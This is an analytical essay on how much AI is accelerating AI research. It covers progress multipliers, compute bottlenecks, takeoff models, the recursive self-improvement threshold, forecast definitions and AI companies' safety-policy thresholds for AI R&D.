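Greenblatt's early conversions show the same sensitivity. In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he guessed that a tenfold labor speed-up would make overall progress about 3.2 times as fast. He also called the square root of the labor speed-up a reasonable starting guess for the speed-up in software progress when compute is scarce. Since he assumed that software supplies two fifths of overall progress, this method makes overall progress only 1.9 times as fast.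 For a threefold labor speed-up, the two estimates are much closer, at 1.6 and 1.3. He expected scarce compute to cancel more of the gain from each successive doubling of labor.

The ceiling of 2 depends on the laboratory's current balance of staff and chips as well as on the nature of research. Equal weights mean that labor and compute hold research back about equally today. If a laboratory had plenty of chips and too few researchers, labor's weight might be 0.9, and the same exponent would give a ceiling of 10.

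### Did Anthropic also add chips?

The ceiling applies only if the laboratory's experiment compute stays at the level it would otherwise have reached. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but experiment compute may still have grown faster. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to add experiment compute, because faster researchers have more ideas worth testing. He calculates that if it did, AI's share of the acceleration would fall below 50 percent.

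For example, if labor and experiment compute both triple, algorithmic progress triples, whatever the elasticity. With *w* at one half, overall progress then doubles, and labor has to speed up only threefold instead of ninefold. With Greenblatt's weights, the threefold labor speed-up alone would have made algorithmic progress 1.8 times as fast and overall progress 1.4 times as fast. AI's help to researchers would thus account for about 40 percent of the increase, and the extra chips for the rest.

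In this case, the 26 percent share and the doubled pace are much easier to reconcile. If the work Claude leads takes no time, people need to do the other 74 percent only 2.2 times as fast to reach a threefold labor speed-up. But Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't check this unless the company publishes its spending on experiments. METR, which saw confidential data on computing power, still gave AI most of the credit.

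Part of this disagreement may be about which gains to credit to AI. The progress multiplier compares the real company with an imagined version that has no AI. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, the imagined company would not have bought them, so AI would get credit for the chips too. If Anthropic would have bought them anyway, AI should get credit only for the faster labor. In an example from Kwa, if compute grew eightfold in two years while the labor speed-up reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, but AI's help to researchers would supply only a factor of two.

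AI labor also uses chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that research may stall for lack of inference compute, the computing power that runs the models, if more capable models cannot make up for the shortage. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it assumes that AI's part of the work uses no chips. Under an equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function, a laboratory that moved a fifth of its experiment chips to running agents would make algorithmic progress 11 percent more slowly than the labor speed-up alone implies.

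### How replaceable is compute?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the first attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute in leading AI laboratories, got opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, labor and compute were strong substitutes, so faster researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. In the second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity was close to zero, so faster researchers could achieve almost nothing without more chips.

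The difference depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If a method that works in a small model usually works in a large one, researchers can make do with the chips they have by thinking harder and designing better small tests. If they can trust only tests near the size of the latest models, each useful test needs more compute every year, and the same chips can run fewer of them. Data on AI companies' research compute and wages are also scarce, so both estimates are uncertain.

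This uncertainty also affects forecasts of full automation. In a separate analysis, Forethought estimated that AI that could fully automate AI research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Under an equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function, making progress eight times as fast without extra chips requires speeding up labor 64-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, only the very bottom of Forethought's range is possible.

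If AI caused most of Anthropic's doubling without extra chips for experiments, the elasticity is not near zero, at least for the experiments the company has needed so far. If extra chips caused much of the doubling, it is little evidence about the elasticity, because progress rises in step with labor and compute when both grow together, whatever the elasticity. A laboratory could test this by giving comparable teams the same AI tools but different amounts of experiment compute, then comparing how much each team improved its training methods.

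## Do takeoff models need the automated share or the progress multiplier?

Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from contributing to its own development to far surpassing human ability. Some modelers estimate how long it would last by starting from the share of tasks that AI can automate and calculating how much faster research becomes as that share grows. Others start from a progress multiplier and estimate its value at each stage of AI's development.

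### Starting from a share of tasks

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long it would take to get from AI that could "readily" automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020, so a task keeps its weight even after automation has made it cheap. AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from changing their software and workflow to use it, and could make the changes within a year if they made this a priority. For AI to readily automate the task, there must also be enough computing power to run it in place of everyone who does the task.

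This is a capability-based definition, although it includes costs and allows a year for adaptation. If every company could profitably automate a task within a year but none did, the task would still count.

The model expresses the gap between two automated shares as a ratio of effective compute. Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20 percent of them, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The effective compute of the largest training run increases with better software, more computing power per dollar, and more spending. In Davidson's simplest calculation, effective compute grows about threefold a year with human effort alone, so takeoff lasts 8 years. A more careful treatment of human investment, with some extra bottlenecks, gives 12 years.

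Davidson then lets AI take over more tasks in software research, hardware research and the wider economy as effective compute grows. This automation speeds up research, which increases effective compute sooner and so automates further tasks. The loop shortens the 12 years to about 5. When he varies all the inputs across their plausible ranges, the median is 3 years, and the middle 80 percent of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

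The length of takeoff also depends on which tasks one counts. The median is 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research, longer than for the economy as a whole. This is because AI research may be easier to automate, in which case it passes the 20 percent mark much earlier.

The model ignores delays between developing AI and deploying it, apart from the year allowed in the definition. Davidson adjusted his personal forecast by eye to allow for such delays and for sudden jumps in ability. His median for the whole economy stayed at 3 years, but he gave a 10 percent chance that takeoff would last more than 20 years.

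Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also uses a share, but only of tasks in the economy as a whole. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software, which together determine effective compute. Effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do, automation raises economic output, and part of that output becomes new investment. In the range where automation is spreading, the share *f* is:

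*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (1 − *d*/*G*)

Here *f*₀ is the share of tasks AI does at the start, *G* is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute between the start of this range and full automation, and *d* is the number of those increases still to come. If *f*₀ is 10 percent and *G* is 4, each tenfold increase adds 22.5 percentage points. Epoch AI sets *f*₀ to the value at which the model's spending on computing matches the real economy's, so nobody has to test AI on a list of tasks to find it.

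GATE represents research as spending and does not distinguish between human and AI researchers. Automation therefore speeds up AI research by making the economy richer, so that it can invest more. Without a change to its parameters, the model could not represent a laboratory whose agents doubled the pace of research on the same budget. Epoch AI chose this approach for simplicity, and argues that money becomes a more suitable measure as research relies less on people.

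The delays in GATE come from construction. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs disproportionately more than expanding it slowly, partly because a chip factory takes around two years to build. An imaginary planner decides where to use AI to maximise the whole society's consumption, and doesn't face the old habits or reluctant managers that a real firm does.

### Starting from a multiplier

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned a progress multiplier to each milestone. They gave 25 to the superhuman AI researcher, 250 to the "superintelligent AI researcher", which is vastly better than the best human at AI research, and 2,000 to artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. They also estimated how long people would need, without AI's help, to get from each milestone to the next by improving software alone.

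The time a step takes is the time people would need divided by the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought people would need 19 years to get from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher. At a constant multiplier of 25, that becomes nine months. If the multiplier instead grows from 25 to 250, by the same proportion with each year's worth of progress, the step takes about three and a half months. The forecast's dates for the two milestones are three to four months apart.

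The human times are even harder to estimate than the multipliers. The 80 percent interval around the 19-year estimate runs from 2.3 to 380 years, so the same step would take anywhere from two weeks to six years. For the next step, to artificial superintelligence, the estimate is 95 years and the interval runs from 2.4 to a million years.

This arithmetic has no separate term for an adoption lag. If a company needed three months to reorganise its research around a new system, a step of three and a half months could take nearly twice as long. A forecaster could include the delay only by lowering the multiplier or adding the extra months afterwards.

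The forecasters later replaced these calculations with a single model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than their previous model did, in large part because they now expect AI to speed up research less before that point. If a milestone is six years away at the pace of people working without AI, it would take two years with an average multiplier of 3 and four years with an average of 1.5. The new model still treats full automation of coding as a capability milestone, so the predicted date doesn't include any delay in putting the system to work.

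### What each input leaves to guesswork

A takeoff model that uses the automated share can account for bottlenecks. If AI can do 90 percent of a laboratory's tasks and nobody can skip the other 10 percent, a modeller can estimate how much the remaining tasks hold research back, and how much faster it would go if AI learned to do half of them. With only a multiplier of 1.7, a modeller can't tell whether the next improvement in AI would raise it to 2 or to 10.

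Using the automated share requires someone to list the tasks, weight them, and decide how much extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. New tasks also keep appearing, as Davidson acknowledges, but Epoch AI describes GATE's set of tasks as simple and static.

Modellers also cannot directly use the shares that laboratories publish. Anthropic's 26 percent is the share of work that Claude led, under supervision, in one company, whereas Davidson's is the share that AI could take over within a year. Claude might already have been able to lead much more of the work than it did, or it might have needed so much correction that some of the 26 percent would not count towards Davidson's share.

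A multiplier is easier to compare with evidence than an automated share. METR's best guesses for October 2026 imply that AI made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, and a forecaster can compare that figure with a model's prediction. However, both multipliers must measure the same kind of progress. *AI 2027* divides the time needed for software progress by its multiplier, so its figures should be compared with AI's effect on algorithmic progress, which was probably larger than the effect on overall progress.

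A forecaster who uses a multiplier still needs a list of tasks, because the definition of each milestone includes one. In a discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critic was startled by the suggestion that a superhuman AI researcher must beat people at almost everything except vision, and asked for examples of what the milestones cover. The reply was that they cover everything researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to improve AI's research abilities. If a milestone covers every task, humans are no longer a bottleneck once AI reaches it, but the forecaster still has to judge how long the hardest task will take to automate.

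Forecasters who use a multiplier can also count the same acceleration twice. Suppose a milestone is 30 index points away and models gain 30 points a year, a pace that already includes a 1.67-fold speedup from AI. If that pace holds, models will reach the milestone in a year. A forecaster who mistakes 30 points a year for the pace without AI will multiply it by 1.67 again, get 50 points a year, and expect the milestone in about seven months. The multiplier applies to the pace people would manage without AI, which is 18 points a year in this example, but nobody can observe that pace.

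The multiplier is therefore the better input for now, because modellers can check it against at least some evidence. But takeoff mostly involves levels of automation that no laboratory has reached. To predict the speed of research at those levels, a modeller must either combine the automated share with an account of bottlenecks or guess the multiplier.

### Fast progress can still slow down

Whichever input a model uses, it must also specify whether progress would keep accelerating. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, isolate this question by assuming that AI does all AI research and that the supply of chips has stopped growing. Better software then acts like a larger research staff, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. But each improvement usually makes the next one harder to find.

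They illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes four papers, twice as many as the first doubling, they need two months again, and the pace stays the same.

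Eth and Davidson express this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month, the next ones take:

| Value of *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
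| 0.7 | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 12 days | 7.6 days |

The multiplier at the moment of full automation sets the length of the first doubling, while *r* determines what happens afterwards. In one of their examples, software at first doubles every three days, about twenty times as fast as they estimate AI was improving in 2025, but *r* is 0.9. The first year then brings about five years' worth of progress at the 2025 pace, the second a year and a half's worth, and the third about one year's worth. Progress can therefore start with a very high multiplier and return to about the 2025 pace within two years.

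*AI 2027* has no *r*, but its estimates imply an answer to the same question. From the second-to-last step to the last, the time people would need rises fivefold, from 19 to 95 years, but the multiplier at the start of the step rises tenfold, from 25 to 250, so the last step is quicker. If people would have needed 400 years for the last step, it would be slower than the one before, even with the same multipliers.

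Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown, and concluded that *r* is probably above 1. Over that period laboratories were also adding chips every year, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from larger experiments. Eth and Davidson see two main obstacles to an explosion: the supply of chips may be fixed, and training each new model can take months. They think laboratories could get around both, because experiments and training runs need less computation as algorithms improve.

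### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Eth and Davidson's condition applies after full automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, gives a condition that also applies while people still do part of the work. It calls an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI alone can keep speeding up progress, without further growth in human staff or chips. Anthropic's doubled pace does not meet this definition by itself, because the company was adding both staff and chips.

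The condition multiplies three quantities, and the acceleration is self-sustaining if the result is above 1:

- *The return to research*: how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1, because both had roughly tripled each year.
- *The gain in research effort from better AI*: the proportion by which research effort grows when models improve by one point on the ECI.
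- *The gain in AI from better algorithms*: how many ECI points come from a given proportional improvement in algorithms. They put this at 6.5, based on how scores rise with training compute.

They know least about the second quantity, so they worked out how large it would have to be. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each extra ECI point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

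They then made a rough estimate of the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model of February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. That is about 9 percent a point over 16 points, well below 15 percent. The true figure was probably lower, because the staff's answer was probably too high and labor is only one input to research. If labor counts for half, a fourfold labor speed-up doubles research effort, or only 4 to 5 percent a point.

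They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, but the condition depends on the gain from the next point. If the gain had risen steadily from 3 to 15 percent a point, the average would still be 9 percent, but the latest models would already have reached the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate listed in the paper is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. The return to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than the paper assumes. If research effort grew fivefold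 a year while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold would be 23 percent.

In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also explained that the paper avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to its own development, others only for feedback strong enough to keep growth accelerating, and others only for improvement without people.

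A loop that passes the test may not pass it for long. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) responds to a common complaint that AI picks only the low-hanging fruit. It compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and no improvement to that process alone can make training more than twice as efficient. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

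The loop might also accelerate only the skills that feed it. AI could become much better at optimising algorithms and at other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics, while improving slowly at everything else. That would not be a full takeoff, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that a narrow system might discover methods that also speed up broader progress.

### Would the loop run out of chips?

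That calibration dates from before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. A week after the assessment came out, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, described how it had changed his mind about three stages of the loop:

- *Better AI provides more research labor.* He now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in ECI had brought a large increase in labor.
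- *More labor produces more total research effort.* He raised his estimate here too, but still thinks that a shortage of compute could limit the gain.
- *More research effort produces better AI.* He thinks this link is slightly stronger than before, since some of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier than expected, as with reinforcement learning.

The first and third stages are partly alternatives. Someone who doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration has to explain it some other way, and one explanation is that research effort of any kind produces more progress than people thought.

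Davidson became much more confident that full automation of AI research will come soon, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks whether it would "could go either way". Even without further acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he believes the world could not handle.

On the second stage, he argues that extra labor had already roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute. In his view, this rules out the strongest bottleneck claim, that faster researchers achieve little unless the supply of chips also grows faster, but leaves open whether a shortage would appear at higher speeds. This reasoning depends on compute growth not having accelerated, and METR was confident of that only for training compute. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic probably added chips for experiments,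 the doubling is much weaker evidence against a bottleneck.

Direct measurements haven't settled how well labor can replace compute in AI laboratories. The first attempt to estimate this, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, gave opposite answers depending on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, calls the findings inconclusive. Experiments do use a lot of compute. The paper cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments and other development.

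Training compute could also limit the loop, because some methods help only large models. Another estimate in the paper puts the yearly improvement in pretraining efficiency at 2.5-fold at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If laboratories stopped building larger models, they might keep discovering better algorithms but benefit little from them. Davidson raises the same possibility, though he takes METR's failure to find any upcoming bottleneck as some evidence against it.

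Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more about experiment compute. Laboratories could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. If doubling either one alone would barely help, compute is a severe bottleneck. But these questions might not reveal a milder one. Doubling the labor speeds up algorithmic progress almost as much when the gain is capped at a factor of 2 as when it has no limit, so no manager could reliably tell the two cases apart. The difference becomes clear at around ten times the labor, but few managers have seen research done at that speed.

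## Which definition suits forecasts?

When people expect AI research to be automated soon, the definition they choose can move the date more than most new evidence does. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple your median forecast". (The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.)

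She guessed that AI would reach adequacy, where it makes some progress without people, in about two years, parity two years after that, and supremacy one year later. Her predicted wait for parity is therefore twice as long as for adequacy, and her predicted wait for supremacy is two and a half times as long. If she had put adequacy 30 years away and kept the same gaps, choosing a later milestone would have lengthened the wait by at most a tenth. All three are capability milestones, so forecasts of deployment or effect could differ by even more.

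### Dates for a coder and dates for a researcher

The AI Futures Project, whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, publishes forecast dates for two milestones that are easy to confuse. A company has an *automated coder* when it would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. By the group's current rough description, a company has a *superhuman AI researcher* when it would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human researchers.

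Kokotajlo's dates for the coder are from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's are from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the group changed its dates for the researcher after METR's November report on Anthropic. Lifland's earlier date for that milestone is from Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

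| Milestone | Forecaster | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | late 2029 (December 2025) | mid-2028 (spring 2026) |
| Automated coder | Lifland | early 2032 (December 2025) | mid-2030 (spring 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | end of 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland | about 2030 (before METR's report) | 2027 (November 2026) |

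In the spring, Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in mid-2028, but by November he expected the harder milestone in 2027. A reader who took both dates as forecasts of "automated AI research" would see a change of about a year and miss that the second forecast was for a harder task.

The November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Mowshowitz thinks that some people are overreacting to METR's report and that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

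METR estimated an effect, and Lifland and colleagues used it to date a capability. They ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. They also tried several simpler extrapolations:

| Evidence extrapolated | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match a progress multiplier of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments ("research taste") | July or September 2027 |
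| Levels of automation at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Labor speed-up reported by staff | mid-2028 |

Also requiring a multiplier of 1.2 in May moved the first date later, because in most of the runs that matched only the November figure, the multiplier had been growing faster than the two figures together imply. The results agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most rely on about a year of events at Anthropic, so they could all be too early if the company's recent progress was unusual.

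### Extending Anthropic's index

Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd that uses the deployment-based definition. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. He considers near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

The forecast date depends a good deal on the assumed growth curve. Claude led about 1 percent of the research in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. If the share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches half in February 2027 and 100 percent in early 2028. Technologies often spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. A standard S-curve through the same two figures reaches half in October 2026 and 90 percent around the end of January 2027. Monthly figures would narrow the choice, but six months is a short period for telling the curves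 apart.

Full automation is even harder to extrapolate, because none of the work was fully autonomous in August and so there is no trend to extend. A forecaster has to assume that work Claude leads under supervision will later need no supervision. The tasks whose results people most want to check may be the last to change.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), published nine months before Todd's forecast, gave a date about five years later than his. Some of the gap is presumably due to evidence that appeared in between, but the two forecasts also predict different things. METR's note uses a model to predict when AI will reach milestones such as the automated coder, while Todd extrapolated from a record of how one company divides its work.

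### Scoring a forecast for 2026

Forecasts of AI's effect on progress are rarer, and one of them has already come due. Greenblatt expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. That looks like a clear miss. But Mowshowitz's one-line summary does not specify what was supposed to speed up, and the answer changes the score:

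| If Greenblatt was forecasting | Figure implied by METR's best guesses |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace compared with its past, whatever the cause | 2 |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's overall progress | 1.67 |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's algorithmic progress | 2.3 |
| AI's effect on overall progress across all developers | 1.3 |

The third figure assumes that algorithms supply half the growth in effective compute. The last figure starts from the 1.4-times acceleration that METR found across all developers and assumes that AI caused 80 percent of it, the same share as at Anthropic. By that last figure, Greenblatt was narrowly right.

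It's unclear from his other estimates which quantity he meant. In the spring he estimated the labor speed-up at Anthropic to be about 1.55. With the weights he used then, this makes algorithmic progress about 1.27 times as fast and overall progress about 1.18 times as fast, both within his range. The date also matters, because if the multiplier was 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, an average for the whole year would be much closer to his forecast than the November figure is.

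If he meant AI's effect on Anthropic's overall progress by the end of the year, he was probably too low. A multiplier of 1.67 requires a labor speed-up of about 3.5 with his weights, more than twice his estimate for the spring. Either AI became much more useful to researchers within months, or faster researchers affected progress more than he thought. We can't tell which from the multiplier alone, though the two explanations have different implications for 2027. But he may have been right, because the bottom of METR's range implies a multiplier of only 1.23.

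Anyone relying on company documents had some warning by late September. Mowshowitz notes that the Claude Opus 5.5 system card already gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Lifland and colleagues report a more precise miss of their own. In August, the version of their model with Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. This forecast specifies a quantity, a threshold and a month, but it is hard to score because METR's best guesses put the multiplier almost exactly at the threshold. The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A 4 percent forecast scores 0.92 if the multiplier was 1.7 and 0.002 if it was 1.69, and nobody can measure it that finely. The model still did badly, because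 it gave a very low probability to an event that now looks about as likely as not. A range for the multiplier would have been easier to grade than the probability of passing one value.

### Why the steps don't multiply

It is tempting to forecast the effect by starting from capability and multiplying the chances of each later step. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance that a system able to do researchers' work will exist by a certain date. If it does, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that laboratories will hand the work to it within six months. If they do, she gives a 60 percent chance that someone will measure a doubled pace of progress within six more months. The chance that all three happen is:

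0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24

This 24 percent is the probability of one route to a doubling. Assistance could double the pace without a system that can do researchers' work, or while laboratories hold back from using one in place of people. To get the probability of a doubling within a year of the date, she has to add those cases. Suppose she gives assistance a 40 percent chance of doubling the pace in each of them, and, to keep the timing simple, that the system arrives exactly on the date if it arrives in time at all:

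| What happens | Probability | Chance of a measured doubling | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system arrives and laboratories hand over the work | 40 percent | 60 percent | 24 percent |
| The system arrives but laboratories don't hand over the work in time | 10 percent | 40 percent | 4 percent |
| The system does not arrive by the date | 50 percent | 40 percent | 20 percent |
| Total | 100 percent | | 48 percent |

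Her probability of a doubling is therefore twice what the multiplication gave. The 40 percent is invented, but it can't sensibly be zero after Anthropic's experience in 2026, when assistance seems to have accounted for most of the gain. If she had no idea what number to use, she could say only that the probability lies between 24 and 84 percent.

She also has to say whether AI alone must account for the doubling, because METR's best guesses for Anthropic meet only the looser standard.

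### What each definition offers a forecaster

Capability data goes back the furthest. According to The Indian Express, the models METR examined at Anthropic included an unreleased one from 2022, whereas the company's automation index begins in February 2026. Estimating an effect takes more data than tracking a capability.

With a capability-based definition, it is hard to say which score corresponds to the milestone. The AI Futures Project originally forecast the arrival of the automated coder from METR's time horizons. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as models improve, so the predicted dates vary enormously.

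They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, because engineers without AI have a speed-up of 1, and estimate how often the remainder doubles. For example, suppose AI makes engineers twice as fast today, the remainder doubles every six months, and an automated coder would make them 17 times as fast. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 16, which takes four doublings, or two years. METR also argues in its February note that such measures can narrow a forecast more than time horizons do. A weakness of these measures is that engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them.

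The tasks a capability forecast covers can matter more than its date. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expects that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that would take people years or even decades, provided that the results are easy to check and the work needs little originality. Yet he puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, up from about 15 percent. Naam's horizons for OpenAI and Google were only minutes long. His requirement of 80 percent success explains part of that contrast, but the difference in tasks probably explains most of it.

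Deployment depends on decisions by a few companies, and trends in technology don't predict those decisions well. A forecaster could be right about what models will be able to do in 2027 but wrong about how much research they lead, because a company paused its agents after an accident or agreed with its rivals to slow down. This makes deployment a poor measure of technical progress, but it is still the right thing to forecast for someone who wants to know whether people will be checking the research.

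The effect matters most to anyone who has to prepare for more capable models, because it determines how much time they have. It also becomes visible late. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster around October 2025, and METR published its finding thirteen months later. In between, Anthropic itself was unsure how large the effect was. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible.

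Outsiders may not agree that an event has happened even after someone has measured it. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic of an intelligence explosion complained that METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. A forecaster who predicts an effect should therefore name in advance whose estimate will settle the question.

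One date is enough when the milestone is decades away or the question concerns a single test. Anyone who expects automated research within about five years should give a date for each of the three definitions, and say which companies and which kind of progress the dates cover. It also helps to state how likely the effect is to come first. The forecaster in the example gives 50 percent to a capable system and 48 percent to a doubling within the following year. A reader given only those figures would probably conclude that she expects the system to cause the doubling, but half of the 48 percent comes from cases where laboratories have not handed the work over.

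## How do companies' safety policies define the threshold?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that lists dangerous levels of AI ability and the precautions that each level calls for. All three include a threshold for AI research. Anthropic's reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. If a company changes how it defines this threshold, it also changes when its precautions begin.

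### From an entry-level researcher to a doubled pace

Anthropic first included AI research in its policy in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company split the threshold into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the upper level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Both levels described abilities, but Anthropic defined the upper one by the ability's effect, much as Greenblatt and Cotra define theirs.

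On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stated in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain the main risks of a model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to publish a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it was doing much of what the threshold required without having to decide whether a model had crossed it.

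Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new threshold referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

That is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, which would make overall progress only 1.21 times as fast if labor and experiment compute matter equally and algorithms supply half the growth in effective compute. In a March survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in output. If the threshold had been based on productivity, the company would have had to reject its own survey to conclude that it hadn't crossed the threshold that spring.

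### The wording of July 2026

Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The company can now meet it in either of two ways. One is a capability-based *replacement test*, which is met if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. This is far more demanding than automating entry-level work, though it still doesn't require the company to replace anyone.

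The other is an *acceleration test*, which is effect-based and has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
- The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has observed over at least three model generations, without significant AI contributions to research.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research or engineering, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
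- If the trend continued, it would have to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each normally grow threefold, making effective compute grow ninefold. At twice that pace, effective compute would grow 81-fold. If training compute still grew only threefold, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold, which is three times its normal pace. That would require a ninefold labor speed-up if labor and experiment compute matter equally.

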